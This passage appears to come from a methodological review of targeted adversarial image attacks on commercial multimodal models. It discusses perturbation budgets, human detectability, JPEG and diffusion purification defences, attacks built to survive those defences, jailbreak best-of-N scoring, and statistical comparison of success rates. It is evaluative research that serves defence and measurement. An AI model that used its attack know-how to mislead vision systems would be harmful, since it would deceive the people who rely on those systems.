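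The perturbation budget an attack needs to succeed half the time distinguishes attacks with similar success rates at ε = 16. On Grok, M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 succeed 95% and 100% of the time at that budget, but M-Attack needs an ε of about 6 to reach 50%, while M-Attack-V2 needs less than 4.

The budget at which an attack reaches 50% success can't replace the whole curve. M-Attack-V2 needs a slightly smaller budget to reach 50% on GPT-6 Luna than on GPT-6 Astra, but at a budget of 16 its success rate is higher on Astra. The measure is also of little use for an attack that never reaches 50%. Testing more budgets between 4 and 16 would make the estimates more precise, but the team would have to recompute every image and pay for another round of queries for each added budget.

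### Why equal budgets allow unequal changes

The budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. Two attacks with the same budget can still differ in how many values they push close to the limit. Two common measures capture this, the average change and the root-mean-square (RMS) change:

average = (1/*n*) Σ |*δᵢ*|, RMS = √( (1/*n*) Σ *δᵢ*² ),

where *n* is the number of pixel values. They are the L1 and L2 norms of the perturbation, scaled for the size of the image. An attack that moved every value by 16 would score 16 on both. One that moved half the values by 16 and left the rest alone would have an average change of 8 and an RMS change of 11.3.

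Li, Zhao and colleagues measured both for the attacks in their main experiment. On the scale of 0 to 255, their figures are:

| Attack | Average change | RMS change | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 9.2 | 95% |
| AttackVLM | 9.2 | 10.5 | 2% |
| AnyAttack | 12.2 | 13.3 | 42% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 15.3 | 9% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 16.3 | 24.2 | 2% |

SSA-CWA changes nearly every pixel value by almost as much as the budget allows. M-Attack changes the image about half as much but succeeds ten times as often. AdvDiffVLM's average change is larger than 16, so it must have exceeded the other attacks' budget.

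Comparing attacks at equal average change instead of equal ε can affect the result. At ε = 8, AnyAttack's average change is 7.1, close to M-Attack's average change at ε = 16, and its success rate on GPT-4o is 13%. M-Attack leads AnyAttack by 53 percentage points when ε is equal and by 82 points when average change is roughly equal.

M-Attack-V2's higher success at ε = 16 might come partly from changing the picture more, since its average change is 9.9, compared with 7.9 for M-Attack in the same tests. But at ε = 8 its average change is only 5.9, and it still does better than M-Attack at ε = 16 on Grok and all three GPT-6 models. Against GPT-6 Luna, it succeeds on 49% of images, compared with 24% for M-Attack. The exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it succeeds on 69%, compared with 88% for M-Attack.

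M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 probably differ in average change because a pixel value reaches the limit only if most steps push it in the same direction. That happens less often with M-Attack, because its gradients are noisier. M-Attack-V2 makes fuller use of the budget, as its developers note.

Wang and colleagues used two standard measures of image quality. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the RMS change on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

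PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 ÷ RMS).

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is better, and any attack that respects a budget of 16 must score at least 24.0. M-Attack scored 28.7, M-Attack-V2 27.1, MPCAttack 26.5, AnyAttack 25.2 and AdvDiffVLM 21.9. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. AdvDiffVLM scored 0.73, nearly level with M-Attack's 0.74, while MPCAttack had the lowest score at 0.64. AdvDiffVLM was therefore worst on PSNR but close to the best on SSIM, which is a good reason to ask people what they notice.

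### What people notice

Zhao, Li and colleagues ran two studies with human viewers. In one, participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 of them perturbed by M-Attack-V2, and labelled each one as perturbed or clean. The table's last row combines the results for perturbed and clean images.

| | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images spotted | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean images wrongly called altered | 6.9% | 2% |
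| All images labelled correctly | 60% | 70% |

The paper gives averages over 10 groups of users but not the number of people in them.

The 42% depends partly on how sure people want to be before they call an image altered, so it isn't the share of images with a visible change. These participants were cautious. At ε = 16 they almost never called a clean image altered, and about 95% of the images they called altered really were. Less cautious viewers would have caught more altered images but also mislabeled more clean ones. Showing the original and altered versions side by side and asking which is which would remove most of the effect of caution.

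But the participants knew some images were altered and were looking for the changes. Someone scrolling past the same picture would probably notice less.

The value of a less visible attack depends on the target model. Halving the perturbation budget from 16 to 8 cut the share of altered images that people spotted from 42% to 27.4%. It also lowered the attack's success rate by two percentage points against Grok 4.7 and by 24 against GPT-6 Astra.

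The other study compared four attacks, all with ε = 16. Each of 10 participants saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each attack. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 32% of M-Attack-V2's and 30% of M-Attack's.

These percentages rank the attacks and are not detection rates. Everyone picked half the images, so the percentages must average 50%, and adding a more conspicuous attack would have lowered the others. M-Attack-V2's 32% therefore can't be compared with the 42% in the labelling study. With 10 participants, the two-point gap between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 is too small to mean much, but the gap between either one and AnyAttack is very large.

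This ranking does not match the numerical measures. SSA-CWA changes pixel values more than AnyAttack does, yet people picked it much less often. AnyAttack's images are slightly closer to the originals by SSIM than M-Attack-V2's (0.70 compared with 0.68), but people found AnyAttack's far more suspicious. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe AnyAttack's perturbations as resembling a template, and a regular pattern may be more noticeable than irregular changes of the same size.

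Neither study asked people what the altered images showed, although an adversarial image is supposed to show a human viewer the same scene as the original. Zhao, Li and colleagues observe that successful perturbations tend to contain clearer shapes related to the target. If viewers could make out a faint elephant in the altered photograph of a dog, a model that mentions an elephant would not be entirely wrong. Asking participants to describe the altered images would show how often people see the target in them.

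### From the file to the vision encoder

The attacker controls the image file but not how the service processes it before it reaches the vision encoder. The service may resize the image, compress it again, or cut it into tiles and encode each one separately. Any of these steps can weaken a perturbation that worked on the surrogate models.

Shrinking an image weakens fine noise more than coarse patterns. If a service shrinks an image by averaging blocks of *k* by *k* pixels, unrelated changes to the pixels in a block partly cancel and their RMS is divided by *k*, so halving the width and height halves it. If every pixel in a block changes by the same amount, the perturbation survives in full. Enlarging an image weakens a perturbation much less, because the new pixels take values between those of their neighbours.

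Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested several such changes. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of an image, asks a multimodal model to describe the rest, and concentrates the perturbation where covering the picture changes the description most. The table gives success rates on 50 images:

| Change to the altered image | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
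| Resize to 512 pixels | 92% | 96% |
| Resize to 768 pixels | 90% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90% to 94% | 90% to 96% |
| Add random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | 78% | 64% |
| Replace each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood | 62% | 56% |

The paper lists 24 figures for VISTA at budgets of 4 and 8, and 23 of them are identical to those that Li, Zhao and colleagues published for M-Attack, even though the attack and the victim models are different. The paper doesn't explain the match, which casts doubt on these figures and the paper's other results.

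The pattern in the table is plausible. VISTA's images are 224 pixels wide, so both resizing tests enlarge them and should do little harm. These tests don't show what would happen if a service shrank a larger image. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes fine detail and has the largest effect. Each image counts for two percentage points, so the small differences between the resizing and JPEG rows could easily be due to chance.

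Tiling changes which part of the picture the encoder processes at once. M-Attack optimises its images on random crops that cover at least half the picture, which should make them fairly tolerant of large tiles. But if a service cut the picture into four equal tiles, each would cover only a quarter of it, less than any crop used in the optimisation. Neither Zhao, Li and colleagues nor Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested tiling separately.

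Tests on a finished product include all these steps, even when outsiders don't know what they are. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 altered images by hand to the web versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and report that 92% succeeded overall, compared with an average of 79% in their API tests. The websites probably didn't make the attack stronger, so the team may have chosen images that already worked well. If the result is right, ordinary processing on these websites doesn't reliably stop such images, but 92% is a poor estimate of how often they succeed.

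### JPEG compression and purification

A defender can also process images to remove perturbations. JPEG compression is the option that takes the least compute. It splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most heavily, so faint detail disappears first.

Purification goes further. The method that these studies use, DiffPure, first mixes the image with random noise:

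*x′* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *n*,

where *x* is the altered image, *n* is the noise, and *a* falls from 1 towards 0 as the strength *t* of the purification increases. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then removes the noise step by step. The noise drowns out the perturbation along with some real detail, and the diffusion model fills the gaps with whatever looks natural.

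Zhao, Li and colleagues tested JPEG at a quality setting of 75 and DiffPure at two strengths. The results for M-Attack-V2 were:

| Model | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure, *t* = 25 | DiffPure, *t* = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 82% | 56% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 20% | 6% |

JPEG compression barely affected the attack on GPT-4o and Claude, but it lowered the success rate on Gemini by 15 points. Under light purification, the attack kept most of its success on GPT-4o but lost most of it on Claude.

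Strong purification (*t* = 75) stopped almost all the attacks. M-Attack-V2 was still the most effective, as the paper notes, but its 7% success rate on GPT-4o is only one more image in 100 than SSA-CWA and AnyAttack managed. With rates this low, the successes could be chance matches.

GPT-4o didn't necessarily describe the other 93% of images correctly either, since purification may have left some too distorted to recognise. Zhao, Li and colleagues say that purification at this strength comes close to generating a new image, but they don't report how well the models described unaltered photographs after the same treatment, so it is unclear how much accuracy on ordinary images a service would lose by using it.

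JPEG looks more useful in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who used 1,000 images, four open models and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. The table gives average success rates across the four models:

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 25.5% | 20.8% | 14.5% |
| M-Attack | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 64.5% | 44.7% | 16.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 77.6% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
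| MPCAttack | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% |

Here, JPEG compression lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate by 19 points, compared with two on GPT-4o. The victim models differed, and the compression settings may have too, but the success threshold and the starting rate probably also matter. If compression made the model's description of the target less exact, the reply could still pass at a threshold of 0.3 but fail at 0.5. A small drop from 99% at the lower threshold may therefore hide a real loss of detail.

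Defences can also change which attack looks stronger. M-Attack beats AdvDiffVLM by 35 points without a defence but falls slightly behind it after DiffPure purification. AdvDiffVLM makes larger changes and produces them with a diffusion model, so DiffPure may preserve more of them as a natural part of the picture. JPEG compression also narrows PRAF-Attack's lead over MPCAttack from 7 points to 2.

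### Attacks that anticipate the defence

In the tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, the attacker computed each image without taking the defence into account. An attacker who expected JPEG or purification could include it in the calculation and look for the perturbation that maximises

(1/*r*) Σⱼ cos( *f*(*Tⱼ*(*x* + *δ*)), *f*(*t*) ), subject to max |*δᵢ*| ≤ ε,

where *T*₁ to *Tᵣ* are versions of the processing step, such as JPEG at several quality settings or purification with different random noise, and *t* is again the target image. M-Attack already does something similar with random crops.

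Both defences make it harder to calculate a useful gradient. JPEG rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded result the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker would have to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation. Purification passes the image through a large network many times, so calculating gradients takes a lot of computation. Its noise also differs on every run, so the attacker would have to average over several runs. These obstacles add computation and make the gradients less accurate, but they don't rule the attack out.

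An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary image instead, so the 97%, 72% and 7% on GPT-4o are only lower bounds, like other transfer rates. Zhao, Li and colleagues did not test an attack that accounts for the defence, so how much better one would do is unknown.

The results suggest that light purification is weak protection. Under it, M-Attack succeeded on 43% of images against GPT-4o and M-Attack-V2 on 72%. M-Attack-V2 was designed to steady the gradients, not to survive purification, so an attack designed to survive it might well succeed more often.

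Strong purification greatly limits the perturbations an attacker can use. To survive it, a perturbation would probably have to consist of coarse shapes that the diffusion model keeps as part of the scene. People might see such shapes more easily, even within a budget of 16, so a test of an informed attack would need its own visibility study.

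## Sampling error and the conditions for a valid comparison

Many success rates against commercial models come from tests on only 100 images. A different random sample of 100 would have given a somewhat different rate, and a second run on the same images might have too. Some published gaps between attacks are no larger than these chance differences. Others are much too large to be due to chance, but they are between attacks that had different resources or faced different tests.

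### How precise a rate from 100 images is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. For adversarial images, the population would be all the pairs of source and target images that the researchers could have picked. The standard error measures how far the rate in a sample typically falls from the rate in the population:

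SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* ),

where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of images. For 60 successes in 100, it is about 5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests.

This simple interval works badly near 0% and 100%. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on all 100 images against Grok 4.7 in one test, which makes the standard error zero and the interval 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval handles such cases better. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

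( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

| Result | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, larger test | 530 of 1,000 | 50% to 56% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

Using ten times as many images makes the interval only about three times narrower, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for a judge's errors, an update to the victim model or a poor choice of surrogates.

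The formulas assume that the attempts are independent, which isn't true if many of them share a perturbation or a photograph. To test their universal attack, Lu and colleagues applied each of 100 perturbations to 30 unseen photographs, making 3,000 attempts. The margin on the 61.7% success rate against GPT-4o is somewhere between about 2 and 10 points either way. It would be about 2 points if all 3,000 attempts were independent, and almost 10 if the 30 results for each perturbation always agreed, because there would then be only 100 independent results.

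The Flickr30K test by Li, Xu and colleagues has a similar problem. The team compared each reply with five captions, and also took source images in order and target images in reverse order. If both came from the same list, each pair of photographs was used twice, with source and target swapped.

For such data, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results. On one reading test, they were three times as large as the simple standard errors. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

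### Comparing two attacks on the same images

When two attacks are tested on the same images, a sample that happens to contain many easy images raises both success rates and may hardly change the gap between them. A test that treats the two rates as independent ignores this and usually overstates the uncertainty in the gap. A paired test accounts for it by comparing the attacks image by image.

In the main comparison by Zhao, Li and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60 of 100 images against GPT-6 Astra and MPCAttack on 48, each with its own surrogates. The paper doesn't list the results for individual images, so this table invents two ways in which those totals could have come about:

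| Result for an image | If the attacks mostly agree | If their results are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 44 | 29 |
| Only M-Attack-V2 succeeds | 16 | 31 |
| Only MPCAttack succeeds | 4 | 19 |
| Both fail | 36 | 21 |

McNemar's test, the usual paired test for successes and failures, uses only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails. If the attacks were equally strong, each of those images would be equally likely to favor either one. In the first column, 20 such images split 16 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time. In the second column, 50 images split 31 to 19, which would happen about 12% of the time. An unpaired test uses only the totals and gives about 9% in both cases.

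Miller gives an equivalent formula for the standard error of the difference:

SE = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* · SE₁ · SE₂ ),

where *r* is the correlation between the two attacks' results. In the first column *r* is about 0.6, and the 12-point lead has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points. Without the correlation, the interval would run from −2 to 26 points and include zero.

Total success counts are sometimes enough to compare two attacks. When Zhao, Li and colleagues gave M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack the same surrogates, the first succeeded on 74 images and the second on 48. The evidence for a real difference is weakest if the attacks share as few successes as possible, which leaves 52 images on which only M-Attack-V2 succeeds and 26 on which only MPCAttack does. A split at least that uneven would still happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. With totals of 60 and 48, that probability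 could be anything from 0.05% to 25%, depending on the overlap, so readers need the results for each image.

The same test works for two models shown the same images. Pairing also reduces the number of images needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between success rates of 60% and 55%, an unpaired test needs about 1,500 images for each attack, while a paired test needs about 620 if the attacks disagree on a fifth of the images. With only 100 images and the same level of disagreement, a paired test can reliably detect a gap of about 12 points, and an unpaired test a gap of about 20.

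### Different results at the same settings

Zhao, Li and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 several times, apparently with the same settings. In every row of this table, the budget was 16, the attack ran for 300 steps with a step size of 1.275, and the surrogates were the same four CLIP encoders.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, 100 pairs | 60% | 61% | 76% | 98% | 95% |
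| Budget test, 100 pairs | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |
| Step-size test, 100 pairs | 69% | 69% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger test, 1,000 pairs | 53% | 52% | 61% | 97% | 88% |

The paper lists no difference in settings that would explain the variation between the first three rows. The team used one random seed throughout, which should fix the choice of crops. The paper reports new images for the 1,000-pair test and for a test of the number of steps, but mentions none for the budget or step-size tests. The commercial models ran with default sampling, so their replies could differ between runs, and a company could also have changed a model in that time.

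Random variation in replies could easily explain the small gaps. The 18-point gap on Luna is harder to explain this way, because chance alone would make two independent samples of 100 differ by that much in under 1% of cases, and reusing the same images should bring the rates closer together. But it is the largest of 15 possible gaps in those three rows, which makes it less surprising.

Luna's results are erratic elsewhere too. As the step size increased from 0.25 to 1.275, M-Attack's success rate on Luna rose from 31% to 41%, fell to 21%, then rose again to 39%. On Gemini, it rose from 46% to 71% and then levelled off at 86% to 87%.

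The variation also affects comparisons between attacks. In the budget test, the results for M-Attack at ε = 16 are the same as in the main comparison, but those for M-Attack-V2 are new, so M-Attack-V2's lead on Luna is 52 points in one test and 34 in the other. With 1,000 pairs, the lead on Luna is 29 points and M-Attack-V2 still beats M-Attack on all five models, so the ranking is much more certain than the size of the lead.

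On Astra and Sol, all three rates from 100 pairs are higher than the rate from 1,000. M-Attack's rate on Astra also falls, from 40% to 28%, so the original 100 pairs may be easier. Tuning may also have contributed to the difference, because the team chose the step size partly because M-Attack-V2 did best with it on Grok and Gemini, apparently using the same 100 pairs.

Larger samples reduce this variation but don't remove it. Li, Xu and colleagues list two sets of results for MPCAttack on four open models, with 1,000 images and apparently the same settings. On GLM-4.1V, the success rate was 58.2% in one set and 62.9% in the other. On InternVL3-8B, it was 88.7% and 91.3%.

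A null test would show how much variation to expect from chance alone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* runs one by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For adversarial images, researchers could run one attack twice, with new random crops and new replies, and measure the gap between the two success rates. One attack's lead over another would have to be clearly larger than that gap to count as a real difference.

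Researchers can also collect several replies to each image and average the results. In Miller's example, where the items' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two replies per item cut the variance of the overall rate by a third and four cut it by half. Adding more replies can't cut it by more than two thirds, because it doesn't reduce the variance that comes from which items were chosen.

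Miller advises against removing the variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to zero. An image that misleads the model in 60% of ordinary replies might then mislead it every time, and one that misleads it in 40% might never succeed. The success rate would look more stable but might no longer describe the model as people use it.

### Repeated attempts

Averaging several replies makes a success rate more precise, but counting an image as a success if *any* reply succeeds can greatly raise the rate. If each reply has a 1% chance of success and 392 replies are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

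Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two jailbreak attacks. For one attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 replies to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising reply and reported a success rate of 89%. The competing attack had one reply per request and scored 31%.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as higher temperatures made the replies more random. They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, although it used a different judge.

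How much repeated tries raise the success rate depends on how success is spread across the images. Suppose the rate for a single try is 20%, and an image counts as a success if at least one try misleads the model. If 20 images in 100 always mislead the model and the other 80 never do, the rate after ten tries is still 20%. If every image misleads it one time in five, the rate after ten tries is 89%. Converting between single-try and ten-try rates therefore requires the results for each image.

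An attacker using adversarial images can ask about the same image again, compute a new perturbation with different random crops, or change the attack's settings, as FOA-Attack does when it retries with more clusters. A success rate based on the best of several tries is reasonable for an attacker who can check the replies and try again, but much less so for one who uploads a single image and never sees the reply.

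The control needs the same number of tries as the adversarial image. If an unaltered photograph had a 2% chance of passing the test on each reply, it would pass at least once in ten replies about 18% of the time.

### When two rates estimate the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that confidence intervals and significance tests cannot rescue a comparison between unlike quantities, so researchers should first define the probability that a success rate is meant to estimate. For a targeted image attack, it could be

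*α* = P( *s*( *L*(*x* + *δ*), *t* ) = 1 ),

where the source image *x* and target image *t* are a random pair from the population of interest, and *L*(*x* + *δ*) is the victim's reply to the altered image. The function *s* is an ideal test of success, equal to 1 if the reply really does report the target's content. In practice, researchers replace the population with a sample and the ideal test with a judge.

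The definition of *α* has several parts. The paper's running example is jailbreaking, but each part has a counterpart for adversarial images:

| Part | Jailbreaks | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The harmful requests that the attacker wants answered | The source images to alter and the targets to have reported |
| Success | What counts as complying with the request | How closely the reply must match the target |
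| Conditions | Access to the model and its settings | Budget, surrogates, computation and feedback from the victim |
| Combining attempts | One reply or the best of many | One reply or the best of many |

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Comparing the two probabilities must make sense for the claim in question (conceptual coherence), and each success rate must be a good measurement of its probability (measurement validity).

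A comparison can be conceptually coherent even if some parts differ, since a study has to vary whatever it is studying, such as the budget or the attack. Problems arise when something else changes too. For example, if one attack is judged at a threshold of 0.3 and another at 0.5, the gap between their success rates reflects both the strength of the attacks and the difficulty of the tests.

Differences in the goals are easy to miss. Jailbreaks may succeed more often in one category of harm just because the requests in that category are easier, so Chouldechova and colleagues warn against concluding from a higher success rate that the model is weaker there.

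Zhao, Li and colleagues tested overhead pictures (satellite and aerial) and chest X-rays as source images. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack succeeded on 48% of the overhead pictures and 31% of the X-rays, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 73% and 83%. Which type of picture looks easier to attack depends on the method, so neither result shows that Claude is generally more vulnerable to one type.

The validity of a comparison depends partly on whether the researchers tuned the attack on the images they used to test it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success rates on the same items from success rates on new ones. M-Attack-V2's rates on its original 100 pairs are partly rates on the same items. The 1,000-pair test is closer to a test on new items, although it includes the original targets.

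Even if two probabilities are comparable, the measurements may not be valid, for example because the test items don't fit the goal. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities, from a widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests, against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, while the other seven were borderline. The equivalent mistake with images is to pair a source and a target that already share a subject. If both show a dog on grass, the model's reply can match the target without any attack.

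Judges can also make different mistakes with different models. If a judge recognises a true success with probability *TPR* and wrongly passes a failure with probability *FPR*, the expected success rate is

*TPR* · *α* + *FPR* · (1 − *α*).

In the paper's example, the attack actually succeeds half the time on both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for every model is therefore not enough for a valid comparison.

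### Matching the attackers' resources

The comparison of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack with shared surrogates meets most of these conditions. Both attacks used the same five encoders, a budget of 16 and 300 steps, and the same judge scored the replies.

| Victim model | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 98% |
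| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 99% |

M-Attack-V2 leads by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models. On the other three, both attacks succeed almost every time, so the test can't distinguish between the attacks.

Li, Xu and colleagues had made a similar check when they introduced MPCAttack. They gave MPCAttack's mix of surrogates to M-Attack and FOA-Attack, then tested all three on four open models. MPCAttack's average success rate was 63.3%. The new surrogates raised FOA-Attack's average from 48.6% to 58.1% and M-Attack's from 44.1% to 51.6%. Almost two thirds of MPCAttack's original lead over FOA-Attack therefore came from the surrogates.

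The paper's claim that MPCAttack still beat the improved attacks by a clear margin holds for GLM-4.1V, where it led FOA-Attack by 16 points. It does not hold for LLaVA-1.5, where MPCAttack led by 1 point, or for Qwen2.5-VL, where it trailed by 0.2 points. Both differences are smaller than the variation between MPCAttack's own runs.

Attacks that run the same number of steps can also use different amounts of computation. M-Attack-V2 with 100 steps beat M-Attack with 500, but in its main experiments it processes ten crops per step instead of one. By the formula that Zhao, Li and colleagues give, each of its steps takes about 17 times as much computation as a step of M-Attack, so its 100 steps take over three times as much as M-Attack's 500. In their timing test, M-Attack-V2 took only 9% longer than M-Attack, but that test used two crops.

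The largest disagreement over one attack concerns SGHA-Attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, match the altered image to several generated pictures of the target caption, using features from the surrogate's inner layers as well as its final one. They reported these targeted success rates on 100 pairs at ε = 16:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, image matching | 0% | 0% | 0% |
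| M-Attack | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| SGHA-Attack | 79% | 67% | 26% |

In tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, SGHA-Attack succeeded on 1% to 4% of images against six newer commercial models. Sampling error can't account for the gap between 79 successes in 100 and four, since the Wilson intervals are 70% to 86% and 2% to 10%. The use of newer models doesn't fully explain the gap either, because in the same study M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against Grok 4.7 and SGHA-Attack on 2%.

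The two teams ran slightly different attacks. The original generated pictures were not available, so Zhao, Li and colleagues used the official code's fallback, which matches the altered image to the single target picture. They also extended the code, which attacks only one encoder, to average over three.

The use of random crops may be a more important difference. Wang, Luo and colleagues obtained their commercial results by building their method into M-Attack's framework, which relies on random crops. Zhao, Li and colleagues describe running the official objective and don't mention crops. If they left the crops out, a rate near zero would be unsurprising, because AttackVLM, which has no random crops, scored 0% in the original study. The 1% to 4% rate is therefore weak evidence about the attack that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested, although it suggests that the released code alone does not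 reproduce their results.

### One set of images or a fresh attack on each model

Researchers can compare models by computing one set of adversarial images and sending it to all of them. This fixed-set design measures how often those particular images mislead each model, which is useful if, say, an altered photograph is already online and people will show it to many different assistants. The images need to be computed only once, and using the same set allows paired tests between models.

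A fixed set of images doesn't show which model is harder to fool in general, because the images may suit one model's encoder better than another's. In an extreme case, attacks on Claude 3.7 succeeded 6% of the time with one pair of surrogates and 70% with another. Chouldechova and colleagues note more generally that using the same procedure everywhere does not guarantee a valid comparison, and that a valid one may need different procedures; for example, a language test has to change with the language.

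In a fresh-attack design, researchers look for the best attack on each model separately, with the same limits on surrogates, computation and queries. The resulting success rates measure how well an attacker with those resources can do against each model. These rates are still lower bounds on a model's vulnerability, but a poor match between the model and one set of surrogates affects them less.

Published studies often fall between the two designs. For M-Attack and the other older attacks, Zhao, Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.75 on Claude and 1 on the other models, so Claude received different images. They chose M-Attack-V2's surrogates by testing on three older models and kept the same surrogates for the GPT-6 models, so the attack was partly tuned to the older models but not to the newer ones.

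Picking the best of several attacks also tends to overstate its success rate, because the winner is often partly lucky. Zhao, Li and colleagues tried six sets of four surrogates on Claude 3.7, and success rates ranged from 59% to 73%, averaging 66%. Six equally good sets, each tested on its own random 100 images, would typically vary by about that much, and the best would score about 72% on average. Since all six sets probably faced the same images, chance should have produced less variation, and some of the differences may be real. Testing the winning set on new images would show how much of its 73% was luck.

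## Success rates across model versions

M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o but 40% against GPT-6 Astra. Against Claude, its success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. All four tests used 100 image pairs, a perturbation budget of 16 and a similarity threshold of 0.3. But the judge and sampling settings changed along with the models, so the models may not account for all of the difference in success rates.

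### M-Attack from GPT-4o to GPT-6

This table follows M-Attack through successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The budget is 16 and the threshold 0.3 throughout.

| Model | Success rate | Image pairs | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 100 | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 1,000 | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 100 | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100 | Zhao, Li and colleagues |
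| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 100 | Zhao, Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 1,000 | Zhao, Li and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 100 | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 100 | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
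| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 100 | Zhao, Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 100 | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.6% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 1,000 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 100 | Zhao, Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 1,000 | Zhao, Li and colleagues |

Most of the decline across GPT versions came between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, where M-Attack's success rate dropped from 98% to 51.6%. The GPT-5.2 test used ten times as many images, but the same increase lowered the rate on GPT-4o by only 8 points. Success rates also fell at a threshold of 0.5, from 67.6% on GPT-5 (Li, Xu and colleagues) to 24.0% on GPT-5.2 (Yuan and colleagues), with 1,000 images in each test.

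The success rate on GPT-6 Astra is lower again, at 28% of 1,000 images, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5.4. The size of this difference is less certain because the two teams used different judges.

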